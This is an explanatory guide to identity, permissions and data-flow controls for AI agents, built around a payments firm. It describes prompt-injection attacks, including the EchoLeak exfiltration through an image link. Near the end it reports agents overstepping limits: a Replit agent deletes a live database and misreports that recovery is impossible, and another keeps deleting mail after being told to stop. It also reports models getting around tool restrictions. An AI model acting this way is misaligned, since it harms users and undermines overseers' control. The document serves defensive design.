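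If three of a firm's agents share an account and one of them pays a false invoice for €9,000, the payment system's log cannot show which agent was responsible. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents erases accountability and makes access slow to withdraw. To stop one agent, the firm would have to change the password or key they all use and update it everywhere the other two need it.

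These accounts often rely on an API key, a long code that a program sends with each request. NIST notes that such a key does not prove who is sending it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds the key can use the account.

A shared account may be enough for identical copies of a program that do the same fixed job. When agents have different jobs, sharing an account saves a little setup time, but the firm can no longer limit, identify or stop each agent separately.

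### The agent's own identity

An agent with its own identity has an account, credentials and permissions that no other agent uses. It can work overnight and while the clerk is on holiday, and the firm can disable it without affecting anything else. Microsoft recommends this arrangement for every agent, with roles built around small tasks such as creating a draft support ticket. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cyber security agency CISA and its partners also recommends giving each agent its own identity with tightly limited rights.

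Both recommendations apply *least privilege*, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Least privilege is harder to maintain than to set up. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the role is quick to assign and the job seems to involve only reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, someone grants more write access than the fixes require, and nobody redesigns the role.

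The same thing could happen with the payments agent. Suppose it starts by reading invoices and is then asked to correct misspelt supplier addresses. The only ready-made role that allows this is "supplier editor", which also allows changes to bank details. The agent can now change those details, even though the firm had decided that only a person may do so and nobody has reversed that decision.

Modest rights in several systems can also add up to broad access. An agent with limited rights to email, files, support tickets and program code may be able to connect information and take actions that nobody would have authorised as a whole. Microsoft therefore recommends reviewing all of an agent's permissions together. It also advises separate roles for reading and writing, extra rights that expire when the work is done, and new approval whenever the job changes substantially.

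Microsoft gives no figures for how often roles widen in this way. Human employees also accumulate access rights over time, and NIST lists this gradual build-up among the long-standing problems of access control. It can happen with delegated access too. If the firm promotes the clerk and opens another 500 files to them, an agent limited only by the clerk's access gains those files on the same day.

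### Calculating what the agent may do

The differences between the options are easier to see as sets of permitted actions. Let U be what the user may do, A what the agent's role allows, T what the current task covers and P what company policy permits for agents. The symbol ∩ means "what these sets have in common". The agent's effective rights, E, are then:

- Delegated access: E = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P
- Own identity: E = A ∩ T ∩ P

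If the agent uses the clerk's password, E equals U. The payment system cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, so it cannot apply special limits to the agent.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegated access in much the same way. In their scheme, an agent may use a resource only if a user with access to it has delegated authority to the agent, the agent is working in a context where access is allowed, and the resource falls within what the user delegated.

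In the payments firm, the clerk may read 300 supplier files and the agent's role covers all 1,200. Suppose company policy bars agents from 40 files involved in legal disputes, 10 of which are among the clerk's 300. For a task that could involve any supplier, the agent can read 290 files (300 − 10) with delegated access and 1,160 (1,200 − 40) with its own identity.

Payment limits work the same way, and the lower one applies. The clerk may pay up to €5,000 without approval and the agent up to €10,000, so under delegated access the agent may pay up to €5,000 without approval.

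| Request | User's login | Delegated access | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one of the clerk's 290 undisputed files | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read one of the clerk's 10 disputed files | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read one of the 870 undisputed files closed to the clerk | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Pay an invoice for €3,200 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay an invoice for €9,000 | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

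A narrow task can make the choice of identity less important. Paying invoice 4711 requires one supplier's file, so if T contains only that file, the agent can read one file under either formula. But the firm should include T in the calculation only if software enforces it. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can still read all 290 or 1,160 files.

### The confused deputy

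Suppose the firm lets its clerks ask the guided agent questions, and the agent has its own identity. A clerk asks, "What does our law firm charge per hour?" The law firm's file is one of the 870 that the agent may read and the clerk may not. The file system checks the agent's rights and correctly allows the request. The agent then tells the clerk the rate, so the clerk has obtained forbidden data without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

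The clerk could also ask the agent to make a €9,000 payment, which is above the clerk's own limit but low enough for the agent to make without approval. Each limit may be sensible on its own, but together they let the clerk spend more than the clerk is authorized to spend, without a manager being asked to approve it.

Security researchers call it the *confused deputy* problem when someone gets a program with greater access rights than their own to use those rights on their behalf. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to where the computer's billing records were stored. A user who could not change those records named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

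The solution is to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's, which puts U back into the formula. The file system can do this itself, or the firm can place a gateway in front of it. Telling the agent to respect the clerk's limits is a weaker safeguard, and Microsoft warns that relying on prompts instead of hard limits exposes the agent to prompt injection.

Delegated access reduces the problem but does not remove it. A fraudster with no access rights at the firm can hide an instruction in an invoice, and an agent that obeys it will use the clerk's rights. The fraudster could then reach 290 files through the agent, compared with 1,160 if the agent used its own identity. Checking the clerk's rights does not protect those 290 files, because the clerk is allowed to read them.

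### Should an agent ever exceed its user's rights?

Ibrahim and Li think an agent should work only under a user's delegation, with every grant of access traceable to a person who is allowed to use the resource. This prevents the clerk from reaching the law firm's file through the agent, and it lets a company reuse its existing staff permissions. Their proofs concern whether the rules are sound, and their benchmarks measure running time on synthetic data, so neither shows how much misuse the scheme would prevent in a working company.

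The case for separate rights is that a user's access reflects the user's job, which may differ greatly from the agent's task. The finance manager may be able to read payroll records and arrange loans, but an agent that pays suppliers needs to do neither. The clerk's access would be too narrow, because the agent could not open 900 of the 1,200 supplier files. Microsoft's task-based roles avoid both problems by basing access on the task.

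The disagreement is sharpest for guided agents, because nobody requests each action and it is unclear who their user is. Under Ibrahim and Li's scheme, the finance manager who set the goal could delegate authority and limit it to supplier payments. The agent's access would then depend on the manager's, so if the manager moved to another department and lost access to the supplier files, the agent would stop until somebody else delegated authority to it. That would force the firm to decide again who is responsible for the agent, but it could also leave suppliers unpaid.

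Both approaches give the agent its own identity and try to keep its access narrow. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them.

The payments firm can therefore use both. When a clerk makes a request, the agent should use delegated access, so that it never does more for the clerk than the clerk could do alone. When the agent works towards its standing goal, it should use its own identity, with a role that covers only supplier payments.

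This only works if the two kinds of work stay separate. South notes that an agent may alternate between acting independently and acting for a user, and Microsoft finds that teams often cannot say which identity applied. They may discover this only when something has gone wrong and they need to establish who authorised an action. The software around the model should therefore select the credentials according to where the request came from. If the model could choose, the clerk might persuade it to use the wider access. The firm also has to control how data moves after the agent has read it, so that what the agent read for its standing work stays out of its answers to the clerk.

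### Agents that serve several people

Companies also add agents to group chats, where 20 people may read the answer to one person's question. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data, and the agent acts with the officer's permissions. Even with a valid token, it might therefore disclose confidential salaries to everyone in the channel, including members who aren't allowed to see them.

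A safe answer can use only information that everyone in the channel may see. For n people, the calculation becomes:

E = U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P

If two clerks can each read 300 supplier files but have only 120 in common, the agent can use at most those 120 when both will see the answer. If a trainee with no access to supplier files joins the channel, the agent can use none of them. The rule is safe, but in a large channel it may leave the agent with almost no information it can use.

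The agent could instead reply privately to the person who asked, using only that person's rights. This loses some of the benefit of a shared channel, but it is much easier to get right. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents. Companies can write their own detailed access rules to handle the overlap, though South expects these to be complicated to implement.

An agent with its own identity may have a role that allows it to read 1,160 files, while the people in the channel may be entitled to read far fewer. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output.

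### Agents that pass work to other agents

The payments agent may hand part of a job to another agent. For example, it might send an invoice in Polish to a translation agent. The translation agent needs only that invoice, not the other supplier files or the right to make payments. Each agent in a chain should have no more access than the agent that gave it the work, so that E₁ ⊇ E₂ ⊇ E₃. South calls this narrowing *scope attenuation*.

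RFC 8693 lets a token record such a chain by placing one "act" claim inside another. The outermost "act" claim identifies the agent making the current request, and those inside it identify the agents that handled the work earlier. A system deciding whether to allow the request must consider only the current agent and the token's top-level claims, since the earlier agents are listed only for information.

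This can let access grow along the chain. Suppose the clerk may read 300 files and asks a discount-checking agent for help. The firm has limited that agent to 100 of the clerk's files. The discount agent passes the job to a reporting agent whose role covers all 1,200 files. The file system compares the clerk's access with the reporting agent's and allows the 300 files that both may read, which is 200 more than the discount agent could read. To prevent this, the authorisation server has to issue the new token for only the original 100 files or fewer.

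South describes two ways to narrow access at each step. The agent can return to the authorisation server for a more limited token, which keeps control in one place. Or it can use a type of token that its holder can restrict without contacting the server. This is faster and suits agents that belong to different organisations, but cancelling the first agent's access may not cancel the tokens it has already passed on.

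Because cancellation may come too late, South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. If the translation agent's credential works for a single read, a delay in cancelling it can expose only one invoice. Ibrahim and Li also describe a limit, K, on how many times agents may pass authority on. An agent with K = 0 has to do the work itself, while one with K = 1 may hand the work to one other agent, which may not pass it further. The payments firm could use K = 1 for translation and K = 0 for payments.

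### Where the standards stand

Companies can build most of these arrangements with existing technology, but products from different vendors may not work together. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April proposal for a new internet standard, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications offer useful parts, including the "act" claim, but do not define a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. One vendor's system may therefore fail to recognise an agent that another vendor's token identifies.

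NIST may eventually provide guidance. On 5 February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents, and invited comments until 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November.

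The project was still at an early stage in mid-November. Its web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), listed the project's status as soliciting comments. NIST had published a summary of the responses and was accepting further feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to release blog posts, an online collection of resources and formal publications.

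NIST's staff think many uses of agents can rely on existing methods of delegation for now. They recommend short-lived tokens that work only for a particular system and a narrow set of operations. They expect more difficulty with agents that consumers bring to a bank or shop, because the business has little or no control over how the agent identifies itself. They also expect people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is just as easy.

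## Limiting which company data the agent can read and pass on

An agent's access rights determine which files it can open, but the firm also has to control what the agent does with their contents. An agent can find a forgotten document, combine it with others and send the result to someone outside the firm without exceeding those rights.

### How company data reaches the model

A language model knows nothing about a firm's private invoices and contracts until software places them in its *context*, the text the model reads before it responds. If the agent knows which file it needs, it can open it with a tool. To search a large collection, it will often use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which works roughly like this:

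1. Software copies the firm's documents, splits them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It stores the passages and their numbers in an index.
3. When the clerk asks a question, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
4. It places the best matches, perhaps ten of them, in the model's context along with the question.
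5. The model uses those passages to write an answer or choose its next step.

Closeness measures only how similar two texts are in meaning. If the clerk asks what the firm pays for legal advice, the best match may be the law firm's contract, which the clerk isn't allowed to read. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, notes that this kind of search can bring up sensitive text that the original application would have hidden. The document system checks who is asking before it opens a contract, but an index made from copies doesn't unless somebody adds that check.

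### Where to check permissions

The firm can check permissions at several points between the original file and the finished answer.

| Where | How the check works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At the source | The document system decides whether this user or agent may open the file | Copies already in the index |
| In the index | Each passage carries a list of permitted readers, and the search skips passages that the requester may not read | Permission changes since the last update |
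| Before text reaches the model | Software checks the retrieved passages again and removes forbidden ones | Malicious instructions in permitted passages, and whatever the model does with the text |
| In the finished answer | Software removes sensitive details | Paraphrases, and anything the agent has already sent through a tool |

A check at the source uses the current permissions, but checking every document for every search would be slow. The index is faster but can be out of date. If the firm closes a file to the clerk at noon and updates the index overnight, the clerk can still retrieve passages from that file all afternoon. A second check at the source, covering only the ten passages the search returned, prevents this and adds little delay.

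Checking permissions only after the search can make answers worse. Suppose seven of the ten best matches come from files the clerk may not read. The software removes them, and the model answers from the remaining three, even though the eleventh-best match is a useful passage the clerk may read. Filtering during the search avoids this, so the firm needs that filter as well as the later check.

Some indexes also record links between documents, such as those from a supplier's file to its director and then to another company the director owns. A search that starts in a permitted file can follow these links into a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks permission at every link. The survey also covers methods of hiding whether a document is in the collection, since a reply like "I can't show you the redundancy agreement" reveals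 to the clerk that an agreement exists. It finds that such protections commonly make retrieval slower, less accurate or less useful.

A firm with poorly organised permissions may want a language model to judge who should see what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this with invented job roles, and the model's access decisions were 85% accurate, which the paper acknowledges is not yet good enough for real use. Some of the errors would disclose a file to the wrong person. Where the firm has recorded who may read a file, ordinary software can look up the answer. A model is more useful for finding files whose permissions look wrong, so that a person can correct them.

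*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that permission checks also offer little protection against prompt injections, because the malicious text may be in a document the requester is allowed to read.

### Files that people could always open

Even accurate permission checks can let an agent reveal something that nobody meant to share. Suppose a director saves a spreadsheet of planned redundancies in a folder open to the whole firm. A clerk could read it at any time but has no reason to look there. Then the clerk asks the agent, "Why are we paying the warehouse's suppliers late?" The spreadsheet mentions closing the warehouse, so the search ranks it highly, and the agent includes the redundancies in its answer.

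This problem is called *oversharing*. The assistant used only the clerk's permissions, but those were too broad, and the file had stayed private only because it was hard to find. Searching by meaning makes it easy to find, even for someone who doesn't know the file exists.

The proper remedy is to correct the permissions, which can take months in a firm with years of old folders. Meanwhile, the firm can leave risky folders out of the index, and staff who need those files can still open them directly. Before launch, somebody should also log in to the assistant as an ordinary employee and ask about salaries, redundancies, medical leave and passwords. Any file that wrongly comes up needs new permissions.

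A guided agent increases the risk because it can find and share sensitive data without anyone asking about it. If many of its 600 daily actions are searches, it may find the redundancy spreadsheet in its first week and mention it in a routine report.

### What harmless files reveal together

Documents that are harmless individually may reveal a secret when combined. The payments firm might receive one invoice for employment law advice, another for valuing the warehouse and a third from a company that helps dismissed workers find jobs. A clerk who processes only one invoice learns little, but an agent that reads all three can infer that the firm plans to close the warehouse and dismiss its staff, even if it never sees the director's spreadsheet.

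This is called *aggregation*, and the risk grows faster than the number of files because n files form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With delegated access, the payments agent could read 290 files, which form 41,905 pairs. With its own identity, it could read four times as many files (1,160), which form about 16 times as many pairs (672,220). Most pairs reveal nothing, but nobody can review them all in advance to find those that do.

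An instructed agent that pays invoice 4711 has no reason to compare it with other suppliers' invoices, but a guided agent may have good reason to, because it is looking for duplicate bills and better terms. The firm can reduce the risk of the guided agent passing on confidential data by giving it only the fields this work requires. To find a duplicate, for example, the agent needs the supplier, date, amount and invoice number, but not a law firm's description of its advice.

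Agents can also quickly infer new personal information, as the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discusses in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on AI agents. Some of these inferences may count as profiling, and the organisation has to manage the new information as carefully as the data it collected. File permissions can restrict access to the original documents, but not to a conclusion that exists only in the agent's context.

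### Permission to read and permission to disclose

The guided agent needs to read one printer's prices to judge whether another printer's offer is good, but it should not tell the second printer what the first one charges. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat reading a document and passing it on as separate permissions, for both people and agents.

Besides sending emails, the agent discloses data when it sends a contract to an online translation service, types a supplier's name into a web search or gives a file to another company's agent. These steps look like part of the agent's research, so a person reviewing only its outgoing messages would miss them.

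A good disclosure rule can also fail because it never reaches the system that should enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to one person. The software records this correctly, then issues the agent a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail server accepts the credential and will deliver any document to anyone. The payments firm has to put its limit on recipients in the credential, in the mail server or in software that checks each message before it leaves.

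### The EchoLeak attack

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, combined a prompt injection with an unintended way for data to leave the company.

An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could place the email in the model's context alongside confidential company documents. The instructions then led the model to add confidential information to the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address and the information in it to the attacker.

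Microsoft already filtered for prompt injections and restricted outside links and images, but the researchers found ways around these defenses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything, and said it knew of no affected customers.

Permission checks would not have prevented this leak, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the confidential documents, and Copilot acted within the employee's permissions. To stop the leak, the system would have needed to detect that an outsider's text had influenced the answer, and that loading the image would send company data to someone not allowed to see it.

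### Tracking data through the agent

*Information-flow control* keeps track of both facts. Ordinary access control is a gate that gives a yes or no when an agent tries to use a resource, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, while information-flow control follows the data after it has passed the gate. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how this works for agents:

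1. **Label the data.** One part of the label lists who may read the data (its confidentiality). The other records whether it comes from a trusted source (its integrity).
2. **Carry the labels along.** When the agent produces something from several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the result. If any source is untrusted, the result is untrusted.
3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the rules for that tool. If the call breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks a person.

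When an agent derives something from two sources, the people who may read the result are those who may read both sources. Suppose a printing company sends the firm an invoice, which is untrusted because it came from outside. The clerk, the finance manager and the printing company may read it. The firm's cash forecast is trusted, and only the finance manager and a director may read it. Anything the agent writes after reading both documents is untrusted because the invoice is, and only the finance manager may read it.

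Kolluri and colleagues use two rules for tool calls. The agent may take an action with serious consequences, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send a message if it meets that condition or if every recipient is allowed to read the message's contents. After reading both the invoice and the cash forecast, the agent would need approval to email the printer proposing a discount, because the email might reveal the forecast. If it had read only the invoice, it could email the printer a question about the invoice. These rules would have blocked EchoLeak, provided the software treated loading an outside image as sending a message.

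The rule for messages guards better against attackers than against mistakes. *Flowsh* (2026), which reviews the same pair of rules, notes that data may still go to unauthorised readers if no attacker influenced the decision. If the clerk accidentally asks the agent to send a contract to the wrong supplier, the agent sends it. A firm that worries more about misdirected email can require both that the recipient is authorised and that no attacker influenced the decision, but this blocks more messages.

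### CaMeL and Fides

Applied literally, the rule for payments would stop the agent from paying any invoice it had read, because every invoice comes from outside. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes the plan. The planning model receives only a placeholder, such as "invoice text 1", which it can pass to other tools. A second model, which cannot take actions, can read the hidden text and answer questions about it.

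In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on anything the tools return during the task. Fides lets the planning model read the hidden text if it needs to, but the whole context then becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer take serious actions without approval.

This suits an instructed agent well. When the clerk types "pay invoice 4711, €3,200", the amount comes from the clerk and the bank details come from the supplier's file, so the agent can pay without reading anything the supplier wrote. A guided agent settling a disputed bill must read the supplier's email to understand the dispute, so it will need approval more often, even with the same tools.

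The second model can also be a weak point. Suppose the planning model asks it whether an email shows that the manager approved a payment, and accepts only "yes" or "no". A fraudster can still write an email that makes it answer "yes". Zhou and Zhang warn that restricting the form of an answer does not give its source the authority to approve anything. The agent should get a manager's approval from the approval system, never from the text of an email.

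### What the protection costs

Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier tests in which systems of this kind reduced agents' task completion rate by up to 30%. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The comparison was uneven because the protected agents had to finish without human help, while the unprotected agents could take serious actions as if somebody had approved every one.

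To make it fairer, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each agent would need. They also built a new agent called Prudentia, which knows the rules in advance and can plan around them. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini model, averaged over five runs, were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking, approval for every serious action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
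| Basic tracking | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, tracking lets an agent do more work on its own. When people could help, a stronger model, o4-mini, completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals using Prudentia, and 75.7% with 36.8 approvals using Fides. A firm would have to decide whether nearly halving the interruptions is worth finishing slightly fewer tasks.

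In a separate test on simulated websites, hidden instructions diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. The tasks, such as posting a comment, were much easier than supplier disputes would be, and the agent could complete them without reading any untrusted text.

The models in these tests are now old, and most of the researchers work at Microsoft and were evaluating their own design. They also assumed that reviewers would stop every malicious action they saw, but Anthropic's paid testers fell far short of that.

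Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because users can *endorse* a document, which means declaring it trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each job. This avoids nine interruptions, but it also endorses any extra job an attacker has hidden in the email.

### Where labels go wrong

A tracking system is only as accurate as its labels. If the redundancy spreadsheet is in a folder open to the whole firm, its label will list everyone as a permitted reader, and the system will let the agent send it to any employee. The firm therefore has to fix oversharing in the permissions.

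Labels also don't protect against some kinds of aggregation. If every member of the finance team may read the three invoices that together reveal the warehouse closure, the rule R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y) allows the whole team to read the conclusion. The rule can never make a result more secret than its sources require. A firm can write a special rule for a sensitive combination, but only if it has identified the combination in advance.

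Too much caution is also a problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a model processes text from many sources together, so it is hard to tell which source affected which part of an answer. The safe assumption is that every source affected every part. Under that assumption, an agent that has read one confidential file during a morning's work may be unable to email anyone afterward. Starting a fresh context for each task helps, because the agent's labels then reflect only what that task required.

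Another solution is *declassification*, a controlled exception that releases restricted data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) treats the agent's working memory as sensitive once the agent reads a sensitive record. A separate call to a language model then compares the protected records with the proposed message and releases the message only if it judges the two to be unrelated. This could let the payments agent confirm a delivery address after reading a confidential contract. But the protection again depends on a model's judgement, so the firm should not rely on this method for the secrets that would do the most damage if leaked.

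### Memory between sessions

Some agents save notes for later use. The payments agent might record that a printer gives a 3% discount for payment within ten days, so that it need not reread the contract each time. But the note is a copy of company data, and it may lack the protections of the original.

If the firm withdraws access to the contract, the agent can't open it again but may still have the note. Zhou and Zhang point out that information the agent has already stored needs separate controls. Each note should therefore keep a link to its source, and the software should check the source's current permissions before putting the note back in the agent's context.

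Information can also lose its trust label when the agent saves it in a note. Suppose a fraudulent invoice states that the supplier's contract has changed and all bills are now due immediately. The agent saves this as a fact about the supplier. A week later it reads its note, which doesn't show that the information came from an outsider, and pays several invoices early. *SPA* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that continue from one request to the next, where this risk arises. Saving the labels with the note would keep it marked as untrusted in later sessions.

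Accidental errors also last longer in memory. Organisations told the ICO that a false item in an agent's memory, whether the agent read it or made it up, could affect many later decisions. A simple reset fixes some errors, but others may require changes to the model. The firm can delete a wrong note from a readable list much more easily than it can find what an agent has absorbed into a long summary.

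An agent that serves several people should keep a separate memory for each, or a clerk may receive an answer based on what the finance manager asked yesterday. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* that the ICO has asked companies how they keep users' data apart. Separate memories will make the agent less helpful at first, since it has to learn some things twice. Facts that everyone may know, such as the printer's opening hours, can go in a shared store.

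### Data collected for another purpose

Data protection law adds a limit that ordinary file permissions cannot express, called *purpose limitation*. An organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose and may not then use it for an incompatible one. The principle covers information about people, such as employees, sole traders and contacts at suppliers, but not a large company's price list.

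A guided agent's goal describes a result but not which data the agent will use to achieve it. Suppose a self-employed electrician emails the firm to explain that an invoice is late because of cancer treatment. The agent infers that the electrician needs money quickly and offers early payment in exchange for a large discount. The discount might count as "worthwhile" under the agent's instructions, and the agent had permission to read the email. But the electrician mentioned the treatment to explain a delay and could not reasonably have expected the firm to use it to bargain.

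The ICO warns that agents may use personal data in unexpected ways as they pursue a goal. Health data belongs to a legally protected *special category*, which organisations may use only if they meet additional conditions. The ICO wants organisations to assess beforehand whether an agent could infer such data, even if its task has nothing to do with health. If an agent is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment.

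An organisation might try to avoid limits on an agent's data by defining the agent's purpose as "managing supplier relationships", which could cover almost anything. The ICO identifies overly broad purposes as a risk. It also rejects giving agents access to information just because it might be useful later. Some organisations it consulted wanted to choose an agent's data in advance and add more once the agent had proved reliable, while others wanted to provide more from the start because context helps agents perform better. Under the ICO's approach, a firm that wants more data to improve performance still has to show that the agent's purpose requires it.

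The firm could list the personal data the payments agent needs for each part of its job. Paying a sole trader requires a name, bank details and the invoice, and answering a query requires the relevant correspondence. Neither requires the trader's medical history, so software could remove health details from emails before the agent reads them. The software will miss some, so the firm should also instruct the agent not to use personal circumstances in negotiations, and should check a sample of the discounts the agent obtains.

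In May 2026 the ICO (2026) announced plans for dedicated guidance on AI agents during 2026/27. On 8 October it opened the call for evidence that Rijo describes, seeking real examples of how organisations decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. The call closed on 20 November, and the answers will inform both the guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The existing law applies in the meantime. In October the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

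The firm must ask the question again whenever it extends the agent's goal. If the finance manager later wants the agent to predict which suppliers might go bankrupt, the agent could use the emails it already reads and would need no new permissions. For sole traders, however, this would mean using their personal correspondence to judge their finances, so the firm must decide whether that purpose is compatible before it changes the instructions.

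## Turning a goal into limits that can be enforced

When a clerk tells an agent to pay invoice 4711, the action is specified, so the firm can work out in advance which file the agent must read and how much it must be able to spend. A goal such as "Pay suppliers on time and take worthwhile discounts" specifies only a result, which an agent could reach in many ways that need different access. The firm has to decide which of these to allow, then express that decision in a form its systems can check.

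### Finding a plan that fits the mandate

Suppose a printing company's invoice is due in 30 days, with a 3% discount for payment within 10 days. The agent has to judge whether the discount is worth paying 20 days early.

| Plan | Access it needs | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the discount with the firm's cost of borrowing, which the finance manager has put at 8% a year | The invoice | Yes |
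| Check the cash forecast for weeks when money will be short | The invoice and the forecast, which only the finance manager and a director may read | No |
| Have an outside service analyse the firm's payment history | The supplier files, and permission to disclose them | No |

Ordinary software can decide whether an early-payment discount is worthwhile by comparing its annual return with the firm's borrowing costs. A discount d for paying t days early earns the firm d/(1 − d) × 365/t a year. The printer's offer earns 0.03/0.97 × 365/20, or about 56%, so the agent accepts it. A discount of 0.3% on the same terms would earn about 5.5%, so the agent would decline it.

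Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look for such a plan before it requests more access. The full version of their rule from the first section adds a standard of quality. The agent searches Π_q(g), the set of plans that achieve a goal g to at least a quality q, for a plan π that fits the mandate:

π ∈ Π_q(g), with A(π) ⊆ G

The quality threshold q also affects access. If the finance manager wants the agent to avoid every early payment that might leave the account short, comparing the discount with borrowing costs is no longer enough, and the agent seems to need the forecast. So whoever sets the threshold partly decides what the agent may see. Here the finance manager could keep the forecast private by giving the agent one figure each week, the amount available for early payments.

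Several plans may fit the mandate, and it is not always clear which is least intrusive. One might involve reading sensitive data inside the firm, while another involves sending less sensitive data to a supplier. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such options with their trade-offs. They also suggest authorising limited exploration first, since an agent may need it to tell what a plan requires. The payments agent, for example, could see a list of invoice dates and amounts before it asks for the contracts behind them. Zhou and Zhang make these proposals in a survey of research and did not test how much they would reduce access.

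### Settling a choice or widening the mandate

As an agent works towards a goal, it learns details that its mandate left open. For example, it may learn from a trusted directory that the authorised recipient of a report is Alice, which settles a choice within the mandate. But copying in Bob because of a request in a document would widen the mandate, and a document has no authority to do that, as the first section explained.

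A deployer can let a source direct the agent within set limits. Zhou and Zhang mention a manager's task list, which an agent may follow as long as the instructions stay within a bounded set of actions. If the finance manager writes "pay the electrician first this week" on the list, the agent can comply because its mandate already lets it choose the order of payments. An entry telling it to lend the electrician €2,000 would need separate approval.

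Some changes widen a mandate without raising any stated limit. Suppose the firm lets the agent pay each of 20 suppliers up to €20,000 a month, or €400,000 in all. If someone adds a supplier to the list, the agent can spend €420,000. Dakota, a payments company, guards against this in its software for agents by letting a customer add a payee only if the mandate also has an overall ceiling on the amount or the number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Customers can always remove payees, since that can only reduce what the agent may spend.

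The payments firm can apply the same test to any change. If a change would let the agent do something it could not do before, the change needs approval from someone authorized to give it.

### Written guidance and enforced limits

The firm can write a limit into the agent's instructions or have software enforce it. IMDA distinguishes controls in the prompt from rule-based and structural ones. The instruction "Do not change bank details" is a control in the prompt, and it relies on the model to follow it. The other two kinds do not. A payment system that refuses unapproved payments above €10,000 is a rule-based control, and giving the agent no tool for editing bank details is a structural one.

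In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored. The freeze was only a written instruction and did not restrict the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

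Yan (2026) describes a similar case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox, and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

An agent can also cause trouble without breaking any written rule. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved killing and used the page's tip form to tell the police that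 it might have seen someone in the area. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

A list of banned actions allows any harmful action its author did not think of. Gaps in a list of permitted actions block useful work instead, so somebody soon complains. When an agent can spend money, blocking useful work does much less damage than allowing a harmful action.

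Enforced limits can also have gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around restrictions on data requiring a token or a fee. Others used link-shortening services to get past limits in their tool for fetching web pages, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and gives no rate for these actions. These cases are still a reason to check every way an agent could do what a limit is meant to prevent. For example, if a payment tool blocks amounts above €10,000 but the agent can also upload a payment file to the bank's website, the tool's limit doesn't apply to the uploaded payments.

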